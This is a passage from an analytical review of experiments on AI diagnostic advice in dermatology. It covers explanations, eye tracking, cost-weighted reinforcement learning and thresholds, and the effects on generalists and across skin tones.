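| Dedicated tracker, 25 dermatologists | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 2.8 points overall, or slightly less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The improvement among the 25 with a dedicated tracker was nearly as large as in the webcam group, but it was not statistically significant. An effect of this size could easily fail to reach significance in such a small group, so this result doesn't confirm the improvement or count much against it.

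The eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. With the AI's diagnosis alone, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations when their final diagnosis agreed with the AI's and 19.6 when it did not. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of mental effort and suggest that dermatologists examine a lesion more thoroughly when they disagree with the AI.

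That is likely, but an ambiguous lesion could cause both the long inspection and the disagreement. Dermatologists also saw the AI's diagnosis together with the image, so anyone who started with a different opinion and then adopted the AI's view counts as agreeing with it. They fixated more often on screens with an explanation, but the extra fixations may come only from reading the text and looking at the outlined region. Fixation counts don't show whether dermatologists used the explanation to judge the advice.

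More experienced dermatologists needed fewer fixations. The correlation was −0.44 with the AI's diagnosis alone and −0.31 with explanations, and it was stronger among those with the dedicated tracker. But experience had no detectable relationship with the gain in accuracy from explanations (−0.08, P = 0.55). The earlier study measured experience by how regularly clinicians used dermoscopy, whereas this one used years as a dermatologist. A doctor can practise for decades without using dermoscopy much, so years of practice may be a poor measure of who understands the listed features. The weak correlation in 2024 may also have been a chance result.

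### Did the explanations really work better in 2025?

Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons why explanations significantly improved accuracy in the later study but not in the earlier one. All three are plausible, but there is little evidence for any of them.

They point out that the clinicians in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and their trust in the AI, which may have distracted them. But those clinicians had to give these ratings both with and without explanations, so the extra work could account for the difference only if it interfered more when an explanation was on the screen.

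The network was also more accurate in 2025 (86.5%, up from 81%), so agreeing with it was correct more often. But if explanations had affected behaviour as they did in 2024, raising agreement by about 2 percentage points when the AI was right and 5 when it was wrong, the higher accuracy would have increased their benefit by only about 0.4 points.

Finally, the later study showed only the feature the network was most confident about, whereas the earlier one could show several. A single feature is quicker to check and more likely to be correct. This is probably the best of the three reasons, although the earlier study already outlined less certain features only when there was nothing more certain to show. Testing it would require giving the same dermatologists both versions.

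Practice may also have made the explanations more useful to the dermatologists in the 2025 study. More than thirty clinicians are credited as collaborators on both studies, and both teams offered that credit to participants, so many of these dermatologists had probably used a similar explanation system before.

However, the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance, even though only one was statistically significant. The 95% intervals calculated from the published P values are roughly −1 to +3 points for the effect of explanations in 2024 and +0.6 to +5 in 2025. A true benefit of one or two points would fit both studies.

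A more serious problem with both studies is that explanations always came last, on images that participants had already diagnosed with the AI's help. No group saw the AI's diagnosis twice without an explanation, so the effect of repetition is unknown. In the Korean experiment with 60 physicians, a second look with added clinical information improved performance by about four points, more than the whole improvement in the eye-tracking study.

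Chanda and colleagues respond by citing radiology research which found that physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered individual lesions, especially after three weeks. But it doesn't rule out an effect of practice with the task or the AI. Randomizing the order of the sessions would have balanced that effect. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have been more diligent in one session than in the other.

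### Explanations written by language models

Concept-based systems need a fixed list of features and dermatologists to annotate them. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Navarini, 2026) examined how long this list needs to be. The study combined four public datasets into 20,411 records with 48 features and used the features to sort skin conditions into nine broad groups. Using only one type of feature, such as shapes or colours, reduced accuracy, but many of the 48 were redundant. A short, varied list may therefore be enough for broad classification, which would reduce the annotators' work and leave the reader fewer features to check. Finer distinctions, such as between an early melanoma and a nevus, may need other features.

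Language models can write explanations without being limited to a list. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three experienced dermatologists each reviewed one report about such a system and five reports about individual lesions. They found the reports clinically relevant and consistent with their intuition. These ratings measure whether the text seems convincing, but not whether it would help a dermatologist reach the right diagnosis or notice a wrong one.

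A logical, well-written explanation can still be based on a misread image. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) tested image-reading language models on real consultation cases, where they did much worse than on public test sets. Dermatologists who reviewed the errors attributed most of them to missed or misdescribed skin features, and fewer to faulty reasoning from those features. The models also relied too heavily on incomplete or misleading notes from the referring clinician.

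A dermatologist who checks the lesion against the text might catch the mistake, which is a reason for explanations to point to a specific place. Readers who cannot make that check are more likely to be misled. The lay participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment lost the most accuracy from wrong advice when a language model had written the explanation. Lay readers may find pictures easier to compare with the skin. *SketchXplain* (2026) evaluated sketches of melanoma warning signs for non-specialists in a qualitative study, but did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

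### A heatmap finding taught to students

Tschandl and colleagues used heatmaps to find a clue that people could learn. Their network was better than human readers at recognizing pigmented actinic keratoses, and they wanted to know why. They computed Grad-CAM maps for all the HAM10000 images and compared the average heat in the surrounding skin with the average heat in the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it predicted another disease, so the surrounding skin mattered more for predictions of actinic keratosis than for other predictions.

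The heatmaps could not show which feature of the background mattered, so Tschandl and colleagues drew on their knowledge of the disease to explain it. Actinic keratoses result from long-term sun damage, which is always present in the skin around them but often absent around other lesions. The researchers suspected that people miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion.

They tested the idea with fourth-year medical students with no previous knowledge of skin cancer detection. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around the lesion, and they took the same test again. Among the 189 students who answered more than half of the questions, correct diagnoses of actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Accuracy across all diseases rose from 55.2%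 to 59.1%.

No group repeated the test without the lesson, but the results for other diseases provide a partial check. A 14.8-point improvement on the six actinic keratosis images, out of 25 in total, would raise the overall score by about 3.6 points, which is nearly the whole observed increase. Average accuracy on the other 19 images therefore barely changed. It should have risen if the students had improved mainly because they had seen the images before, and fallen if the hint had merely led them to answer "actinic keratosis" more often.

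The clue therefore probably helped, although the students still missed more than half of the actinic keratoses. Because the second test followed immediately, the experiment does not show whether they remembered the clue a month later or could use it on new images. Experienced dermatologists might gain less, since some already look at the surrounding skin.

The lesson depended on the network being free to use the background. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained theirs to concentrate on regions that dermatologists had outlined, and treated heat-map highlights outside the lesion as a sign of misleading associations. This is reasonable for distinguishing melanomas from nevi, because rulers and pen marks usually lie outside the lesion and the surrounding skin provides little useful information. But Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to give human-like explanations may lose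 the ability to recognize patterns that people have not noticed. The students in the Vienna experiment had to learn a pattern of this kind.

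## Advice weighted by the cost of mistakes

The advice in the experiments so far ranked diagnoses by probability. Dermatologists also have to decide what to do about a lesion, and the most probable diagnosis can be a poor guide because missing a melanoma does far more harm than removing a harmless mole.

### When to remove a probable mole

Suppose a network gives a lesion an 80% probability of being a nevus, 15% of being a melanoma and 5% of being a benign keratosis. Suppose also that missing a melanoma is 10 times as harmful as a needless excision, and that correct decisions do no harm. If the percentages are accurate, leaving 100 such lesions alone would miss 15 melanomas, which is as harmful as 150 needless excisions. Removing them all would mean only 85 needless excisions, so removal is the better choice even though nevus is the most likely diagnosis.

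If the probability of melanoma is p, leaving the lesion costs 10 × p on average and removing it costs 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%, and above that excision is right. For any pair of costs:

threshold = cost of a needless excision / (cost of a needless excision + cost of a miss)

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) proves this rule and gives a screening example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. A threshold of 50% is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) contrasts this symmetric case with unequal costs. By the same formula, the 17% cutoff that the Vienna group derived from its readers' behaviour implies that the readers treated a miss as about five times as bad as a false alarm.

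The rule depends on accurate percentages. If a network assigns a 5% chance of melanoma to a group of lesions of which 15% are melanomas, a doctor with a 9% threshold will leave them all in place. The rule also covers only two outcomes. With seven diagnoses there are 42 possible errors, and someone has to assign a cost to each. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which credits Pauker and Kassirer with bringing error costs into clinical decision-making, says that this growth in the number of costs makes them hard to use with many categories.

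### A reward table written by dermatologists

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues trained a classifier to take into account how serious each mistake would be. They started from a reward table with a row for each of the seven true diagnoses and a column for each diagnosis the model could choose. Each number in the table rated how good or bad that choice would be for that true diagnosis. Three expert dermatologists, all co-authors of the study, agreed on the table in advance.

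Here is an invented table with only three diagnoses:

| True diagnosis | Choose melanoma | Choose basal cell carcinoma | Choose nevus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | +5 | −2 | −10 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | −1 | +3 | −6 |
| Nevus | −2 | −2 | +1 |

For a lesion with probabilities of 20% for melanoma, 10% for basal cell carcinoma and 70% for nevus, choosing "nevus" has an expected reward of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−6) + 0.7 × 1, or −1.9. The expected reward is −1.5 for "basal cell carcinoma" and −0.5 for "melanoma", so melanoma is the best answer even though its probability is only 20%.

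Ordinary supervised training does not use such a table. It usually minimizes cross-entropy, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true diagnosis. If a network gives the correct diagnosis of melanoma a 10% probability, it receives the same penalty whether it puts the other 90% on nevus or on basal cell carcinoma, although only the nevus mistake would send the patient home. Barata and colleagues trained their baseline model this way on the HAM10000 images, with weights that depended on how common each disease was. Such weights stop a network from neglecting rare diseases, but they don't reflect how dangerous each disease is. HAM10000 has about ten times as many melanomas as dermatofibromas, which are benign.

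They then trained a second, smaller network on top of the first by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. Its parts were as follows:

- The state, which is the information available before each decision, consisted of the first network's probabilities for the lesion and its feature vector.
- The action was the choice of one of the seven diagnoses.
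- The reward was the number in the table for that choice and the true diagnosis.

The method, deep Q-learning, estimates the total reward to expect from each action, called its Q-value. During training, the program usually chose the diagnosis with the highest Q-value but sometimes picked one at random to learn what rewards other choices would produce. It stored up to 10,000 past decisions and repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the rewards received.

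Q-learning was designed for sequences in which one action changes the next situation, as in a game. Diagnosing one lesion doesn't change the next, so a Q-value here is essentially the expected reward in the worked example. Barata and colleagues found that the number of lesions in a training sequence hardly mattered, which is consistent with this. One could therefore skip the reinforcement learning and multiply the first network's probabilities by the table. The extra training might still help where those probabilities are inaccurate, because the second network also used the image features.

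Moving a threshold is even simpler, because the trained network stays the same and a clinic changes only the probability at which it acts. Reinforcement learning requires retraining when priorities change, which Barata and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

### More melanomas found, more mistakes elsewhere

Both models classified the 1,511 test images from the ISIC 2018 contest.

| | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning model |
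|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma | 79.6% | 87.1% |
| Average accuracy | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Images misclassified | 298 | 333 |

The gain for melanoma came mainly from lesions that the supervised model had called nevi. Barata and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained, but one of the last two rows shows an improvement and the other a decline. The average appears to be balanced accuracy, whereas plain accuracy, calculated from the misclassified images, fell from 80.3% to 78.0%.

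By the same counts, the new model recognized about 31 more of the 171 melanomas and 7 more of the 93 basal cell carcinomas. Since its total number of errors still rose by 35, it must have made about 73 more mistakes on the other 1,247 images, where the share of correct diagnoses fell from about 83% to 77%. That is about two new mistakes for each additional cancer recognized, which only roughly indicates the loss of specificity because some of those mistakes confuse one harmless condition with another.

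That is a good trade if missing a melanoma counts as 10 times as bad as a mistake on another lesion. But if only one lesion in 100 were a melanoma, the same rates would mean about 1.8 more melanomas recognized per 1,000 lesions and 58 more mistakes on the rest. If every one of those mistakes led to an excision, the harm would outweigh the benefit at the same 10-to-1 weighting. A clinic where melanomas are this rare would need to correct the model for its own mix of lesions before using it.

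The new model also spread its percentages more widely. Barata and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one diagnosis gets 100% and rises as the percentages even out. The supervised model's median entropy was about 0.3 bits, which corresponds to a split of 95% and 5%. The new model's median was 1.46 bits, close to a split of 55%, 25% and 20%. On misclassified images the median rose from 1.13 to 1.81 bits, and they conclude that the reward table reduced overconfidence.

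But a doctor wants uncertainty to be higher when the advice is wrong than when it is right, and by that standard the new model may be worse. For the supervised model, the middle half of all images had entropies from 0.04 to 0.97 bits, and the middle half of its errors from 0.82 to 1.49, so the ranges barely overlapped. For the new model, the ranges were 0.75 to 1.80 and 0.90 to 2.32, which overlapped much more, so an uncertain answer was a weaker warning of a mistake. The new model was generally less certain than the supervised model, but it was more certain about correctly recognized melanomas.

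The model's percentages are derived from Q-values, which are expected rewards, so they combine how likely a disease is with how bad it would be to miss it. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma 40%" as a plain probability and then adds the usual caution is counting the harm of a missed melanoma twice.

### Eighty-nine dermatologists diagnose and decide

Between November 2022 and February 2023, 89 dermatologists tested both models on DermaChallenge, the platform used in the earlier Vienna experiments. They completed 613 batches of ten images, each with three nevi, two melanomas and one example of every other disease. For each image they gave a diagnosis without help, then saw multiclass probabilities from one of the two models and answered again. They also chose whether to dismiss the lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or excise it.

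Barata and colleagues counted excision as the best management for melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, local treatment for actinic keratosis, and dismissal for all benign lesions.

| | Without AI | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
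| Best management chosen for melanoma | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

Both kinds of advice came after an unaided first look, so a second look can't explain the difference between them. The difference is clear for melanoma, where the intervals don't overlap (61.3% to 77.0% and 77.7% to 89.0%). For management of all lesions they do overlap (58.0% to 65.3% and 61.7% to 68.9%), so the evidence that the new model led to better decisions than the old one is weaker. The image batches also favoured the new model. Melanomas made up a fifth of the images, so the 14.5-point difference on melanoma accounts for about 3 points of the 4.6-point difference in correct diagnoses.

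The table shows why management decisions should be measured separately from diagnoses. Without AI, the dermatologists recognized 62.4% of the melanomas but chose excision for 70.1%, so they chose to excise some that they had misdiagnosed, and the wrong diagnosis did no harm in those cases. Across all diseases, it was more common for them to make the right diagnosis but not the "best" management decision. Even with the better model, they diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly but made the "best" decision in only 65%.

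Part of that shortfall comes from the scoring. Monitoring never counted as the best option, so a dermatologist who arranged to recheck a doubtful mole in three months got no credit. The scoring also treated a needless excision and a dismissed melanoma as equally wrong, even though the study's premise was that such mistakes are not equally serious.

Barata and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists improved because the new model was less overconfident. A simpler explanation is that the new model ranked melanoma first more often. In the earlier Vienna experiment, readers who changed their answer nearly always moved to the top-ranked diagnosis. A third group, shown the supervised model's percentages shifted towards melanoma by a simple formula, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

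### Physicians who unknowingly reviewed their own patients

An earlier experiment in Tschandl and colleagues' 2020 study started from decisions that physicians had made in the clinic. The researchers searched the Vienna department's records from April to September 2019 for excised lesions with a definite tissue diagnosis, and found 79 whose physicians had each handled several such cases. Eight dermatologists and three residents then reviewed lesions from their own patients on a screen, with the patient's age and sex, the lesion's site, photographs, dermoscopic images and the network's multiclass probabilities. Nobody told them that they had treated these patients before.

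For benign lesions, 7 of 45 decisions (15.5%) changed from excision to monitoring. Tschandl and colleagues report no increase in unsafe changes for malignant lesions. Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%.

The result is encouraging because the original decisions were real clinical decisions, made by someone who could examine the patient. The physicians had less information on the screen and still did better. But 7 of 45 is a small number, compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 29%. The sample also contained only lesions that the physicians had decided to remove. Some of those decisions must have been close, and physicians will reverse some close decisions on a second look even without AI. No group reviewed its cases without the probabilities, so the size of that effect is unknown.

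These physicians had presumably received the pathology reports on their patients, so anyone who recognized a case may have remembered the diagnosis. Monitoring is also easier to choose on a screen, where a wrong choice harms no patient.

A survey of dermatologists suggests that changes from excision to monitoring would be less common in practice. According to *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if AI called it malignant, but 73% said that a benign result from AI would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they found suspicious. People behave this way when missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. AI advice could therefore add operations without preventing many. Measuring how many excisions result would require trials with patients.

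### Rewards against thresholds

Barata and colleagues also compared their method with thresholds in a test without readers. They asked 12 dermatologists experienced in treating skin tumours for their own reward tables and thresholds, and used the ten complete replies.

In the simplest case, the only choices were to dismiss or excise. Excising lesions with a malignancy probability above 50% removed 78.2% of the malignant ones. Using the experts' thresholds instead removed 88.9% on average, and using their reward tables removed 88.0%. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%, and the difference between thresholds and reward tables could be due to chance.

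When local treatment was added as an option, the simpler method, thresholds, did better on malignant lesions than reinforcement learning. Of the 307 lesions that needed treatment, following the most probable diagnosis mismanaged 21.8%, reinforcement learning 13.4%, and thresholds 5.2%. A method can do well on this measure by treating too many harmless lesions, so these results don't show which was better overall, but they give no reason to prefer reinforcement learning over thresholds.

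Reinforcement learning performed better only for patients with many moles. The team used 7,375 lesions, including 55 very early melanomas, from 524 patients under observation in Vienna. The program now processed all of a patient's lesions as one sequence and compared each with that patient's average.

| Rule | Melanomas removed, of 55 | Patients losing more than three benign lesions, of 524 |
|---|---|---|
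| Most probable diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Median of the experts' thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest of the experts' thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 23 |

The reinforcement learning model would also have recommended monitoring 11 of the other melanomas and dismissing the remaining 10. This would have meant monitoring 3,045 benign lesions as well, nearly six per patient.

The option to monitor a lesion raises the melanoma probability needed to justify excision. In an example where a missed melanoma still costs 10 and an unnecessary excision 1, monitoring might cost 0.2 for a benign lesion and 3 for a melanoma, because treatment is delayed. Expected cost is then lowest when doctors dismiss lesions with a melanoma probability below about 3%, monitor those between 3% and about 21%, and excise the rest. Without monitoring, the excision threshold was about 9%. The experts in Barata's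 study likewise set only a moderate penalty for monitoring a melanoma, since most melanomas found in monitored patients grow slowly.

The comparison somewhat favoured the reinforcement learning model, which had trained on other patients from the same group and could judge each mole against its neighbours. The thresholds used probabilities from a classifier that had trained on HAM10000 and assessed each lesion separately. Some of the model's advantage probably comes from having better information, which a threshold rule could also use.

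### Whose priorities?

The table above shows the effect of the experts' disagreement. With the same classifier, replacing their median threshold with that of the most cautious expert would raise the number of melanomas removed from 14 to 27 and the number of patients who lose more than three harmless lesions from 13 to 98. Using the median obscures this choice, and a patient treated according to it might have preferred the threshold of either the most or the least cautious expert.

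Barata and colleagues acknowledge that they asked physicians and not patients. They imagine doctors and patients writing reward tables together, and argue that a table at least makes priorities visible, whereas an ordinary classifier has unstated priorities built in. That is a good argument for writing priorities down, but it applies equally to a threshold, which a doctor can change during a consultation. In their own tests, changing the reward table either made only a minor difference to the model or made its results worse. This suggests that the results don't depend on the exact numbers, but also that a new table might hardly change the advice for a patient with unusual priorities.

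Patients and clinicians seem to want different things. Jones, Calanzani and colleagues (2025), in *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, interviewed 29 people, most of them in the United Kingdom. Patients and members of the public wanted above all to avoid missed cancers. Some clinicians worried that a tool with low specificity would send many more people to already strained services, and clinicians thought it might be safer to concentrate on recognizing common harmless lesions. Every group found it hard to say where to draw the line between benign and malignant. Several participants suggested a middle band for further assessment or monitoring, similar to the one in the calculation above.

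A health system may have different priorities. Where dermatologists are scarce, monitoring six moles per patient may be a greater burden than a few extra excisions. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) based its costs for the seven HAM10000 diagnoses on United States billing prices instead of expert judgment. It priced suspected melanoma as an office visit plus a wide excisional biopsy, and grouped actinic keratoses with nevi because both need only a routine visit. These prices cover investigating a lesion but not the consequences for a patient whose melanoma nobody investigates. A cost table built from them alone would lead to very different advice from one written by dermatologists.

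In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that no technical method can settle such choices. Multiplying one kind of error by a factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which would probably include melanoma detectors, but it doesn't specify a number. Developers must state and justify their accuracy measures, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now being prepared to let developers largely decide how to weigh errors.

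Later work on rewards for skin diagnosis has mostly moved away from explicit penalties for mistakes. *gPSRM* (2024) derives its reward function from data, but data can show only how often a mistake happens, so someone still has to decide how bad it is. *Skin-R1* (2025) trains a model that reasons about images in words, and part of its reward is for telling malignant from benign. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) uses a scoring model tuned to match physicians' ratings of diagnostic texts, so its scores reflect what physicians think of an explanation rather than the harm of a missed melanoma.

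The closest example of a joint table comes from outside dermatology. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that combines a community's and physicians' views of the same case, with one adjustable weight between them. The weight shifted towards the physicians' views when the community's feedback was noisier, and towards the community's views when the physicians' feedback was more biased. All the preferences were simulated, so the study shows that the weight adjusts sensibly to unreliable feedback, but not whose views should take priority when both groups have clearly stated what they want.

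## Primary care physicians and nurse practitioners with AI advice

Most people with a skin complaint first see a generalist, such as a primary care physician or a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients). *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis in Primary Care* reports that skin problems account for about 20% of all visits to general practitioners, and cites diagnostic accuracies of 24% to 70% for doctors who are not dermatologists.

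These generalists also decide who sees a dermatologist. In Catalonia, about 7.6% of the population visit a primary care centre about their skin each year, and doctors refer about 35% of them to a specialist, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Diagnostic Decision Support Tool in Skin Disease*. Dermatologists don't see the other 65% or so, so they can't correct a generalist's mistakes about those patients.

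AI advice could help generalists diagnose skin disease or decide which patients to refer. Most experiments have measured only diagnosis. In *Deep Neural Frameworks Improve the Accuracy of General Practitioners*, Lucius and colleagues suggest using classifiers to select patients for referral, but their experiment with 19 physicians in Argentina tested only how well the physicians classified images.

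### Forty clinicians and 1,048 cases

*Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Jain, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested AI advice on cases covering 120 skin conditions, a much wider range than pigmented lesions alone. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners read past cases from teledermatology, in which a dermatologist gives an opinion on photographs and notes sent from elsewhere. Each clinician read every case once, with AI advice on a random half of them, for a total of about 42,000 readings.

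The advice consisted of up to five suggested diagnoses, a confidence level and similar images. Three dermatologists from a pool of 12 supplied the reference diagnosis for each case.

*Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* (Way, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports the results with a later breakdown by patient group. With AI advice, agreement with the dermatologists rose from 48% to 58% for primary care physicians and from 46% to 58% for nurse practitioners.

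The AI's first suggestion matched the reference diagnosis in 63% of cases, so a clinician who always copied it would have done better than the average clinician who used judgment. Clinicians could have beaten 63%, because the tool often listed other possible diagnoses. But they passed over a correct first suggestion more often than they replaced a wrong one with the right diagnosis. It is unknown how often the advice led clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis.

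The panel's opinion is also a weaker reference standard than a tissue diagnosis. The AI was trained on 64,837 images from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two American states. Krakowski and colleagues call the test external because its cases came from a different period, but testing on photographs from an unfamiliar health system would be more demanding.

Google developed the tool, and its researchers ran the study. Of the twelve studies in Krakowski and colleagues' review, only this one and Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment had private-sector funding. Random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor to bias the comparison between aided and unaided readings, but a sponsor could more easily influence the choice of cases. The developers had enriched the case set instead of taking patients as they came. Repeating the test with an independent team and its own cases would be more informative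 than another analysis of these readings.

### A weaker and a stronger aid

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, directly compared primary care physicians with dermatologists and varied the accuracy of the AI advice. Physicians from 39 countries took part online. The main analysis covers the first ten images diagnosed by each of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians, excluding an easy acne image used as an attention check.

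The 364 images showed 46 diseases, mostly ones that look like rashes. Eight diseases made up 78% of the images, including eczema, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that can resemble a harmless rash. Physicians typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the AI's suggestion differed from their answer, they could make the suggestion their leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. They then learned the reference diagnosis.

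The weaker AI aid was a real network whose first choice was right 47% of the time. The stronger aid was a deception. The researchers made it by correcting most of the same network's mistakes, chosen at random, which raised its accuracy to 84%. They did not tell participants how accurate either aid was.

A real network with 84% accuracy would probably help less than this imitation. Its mistakes would cluster on difficult images, where physicians most need advice, whereas random correction fixes mistakes on difficult and easy images alike.

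| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, unaided | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, weaker aid | 36% | 22% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list, unaided | 37% | 17% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list, weaker aid | 60% | 47% |
| Changed the list after advice, weaker aid | 40% | 54% |
| Changed the list after advice, stronger aid | 47% | 61% |

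(The first four rows cover the eight main diseases. The last two cover only images on which both aids made the same prediction.)

Even the dermatologists did poorly, largely because they had only a single photograph, with no patient history or multiple-choice list. Groh and colleagues report that the AI aid made dermatologists 33% more accurate and primary care physicians 69% more accurate. Both groups gained nine percentage points, and the relative gain was larger for primary care physicians only because they were less accurate without the aid.

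Generalists gained more than dermatologists when the right disease could be anywhere on the list, 30 percentage points against 23. These figures fall by only one point if the AI's suggestion replaces the third diagnosis instead of being added as a fourth. Generalists evidently recognized many good suggestions as possible but could not tell that these were the most likely diagnoses. That may be enough for referral decisions, because a doctor who lists lymphoma third can still send the patient to a specialist.

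Primary care physicians' leading diagnoses were four percentage points more accurate than those of unaided dermatologists when the physicians used the stronger aid, but still five points less accurate when they used the weaker one.

The last two rows of the table bear on whether people adjust to the quality of an adviser, which the earlier experiments left open. The aids made identical predictions on these images, but physicians more often followed the predictions of the aid that had been right more often on other images. They presumably learned how reliable the aid was from the feedback after each case, and this took fewer than ten cases. But the published rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so they show only a general adjustment, not whether physicians became better at spotting mistakes.

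### Wrong suggestions and the order of the buttons

Wrong advice seems to have done little harm in this experiment. On images where the aid was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by 1.2 points in both groups, which could be due to chance. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of observations.

That last figure understates the risk of losing a correct diagnosis, because most physicians had none to lose. If primary care physicians were right on about 13% of these images, as they were on the main diseases generally, 2% of all observations would be about 15% of their correct answers. For dermatologists, it would be about 7%. Both shares are well below the 39% of correct answers that dermatologists gave up in Maron and colleagues' experiment.

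The procedure also made wrong suggestions easier to resist. When the network's output was "other", the software suggested one of the less common diseases at random. Many of these suggestions must have been implausible, like the randomly altered percentages in the Vienna experiment. A physician who half believed a suggestion could also add it to the list without giving up the first answer.

With AI suggestions, the average number of wrong diagnoses on a physician's list rose from 1.55 to 1.72 among generalists and from 1.40 to 1.58 among dermatologists. When all three of their own diagnoses and the AI's suggestion were wrong, generalists ranked the suggestion first 14% of the time and dermatologists 10%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change accuracy, but it can change the patient's care. For example, a doctor who might have referred a puzzling rash may stop worrying about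 it if the AI wrongly suggests a harmless condition.

Groh and colleagues recorded referral and biopsy decisions before the AI's suggestion appeared, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestion changed them. Unaided, the primary care physicians would have referred 28% of cases to a dermatologist and sent 7% for biopsy, while dermatologists would have sent 28% for biopsy.

The screen layout also affected accuracy. Half the participants had the button for changing the leading diagnosis at the top, and the others had it at the bottom. The second group chose it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion to the list nine points more often. Their leading diagnoses were less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary care physicians. This difference could cancel most or all of the nine-point gain from the weaker aid. The button's position did not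 affect whether people ignored a suggestion.

### Equal accuracy across skin tones, unequal benefit

Inflamed skin looks different on light and dark skin tones. The Lyme disease rash, typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, may be brown, purple or nearly black on dark skin. Groh and colleagues chose images spread almost evenly over the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). They counted types 5 and 6 as dark.

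Without AI, physicians were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The gap was seven points for primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients, when a case counted as correct if any of their three diagnoses was right. Both dermatologists and generalists would have ordered a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma less often on dark skin. But generalists were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, which would catch some of their mistakes.

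The network was about equally accurate on every skin type. With its advice, primary care physicians became more accurate on both light and dark skin, but the gap in their accuracy between the two widened by about five percentage points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

AI advice can widen the gap in generalists' accuracy between light and dark skin even when the AI is equally accurate on both. Suppose generalists are first right on 15% of images of light skin and 12% of images of dark skin, and the AI is right on 47% of both. If generalists who are first wrong adopt the AI's right suggestions 30% of the time on light skin, their accuracy rises by 0.85 × 0.47 × 0.30, or 12 percentage points. If they adopt only 17% on dark skin, it rises by 0.88 × 0.47 × 0.17, or 7 points. Ignoring any right answers they abandon, the gap grows from 3 points to 8. The adoption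 rates are invented, but a classifier can pass every fairness test and still produce this result, because the gap widens when readers accept its suggestions less often on dark skin.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI aid presents diagnoses that generalists cannot rule out on dark skin, because they know less about how diseases look on it. This fits the finding that dermatologists did not show the effect. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and the results would be the same if generalists simply distrusted the AI on dark skin.

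In the Google experiment, Way and colleagues found that the gap between the patient groups with the highest and lowest agreement hardly widened with AI advice. It went from 5.3 to 6.6 points for primary care physicians and from 5.2 to 6.0 for nurse practitioners. Agreement rose by 8 to 15 points in every patient group and was on average highest for Black or African American patients.

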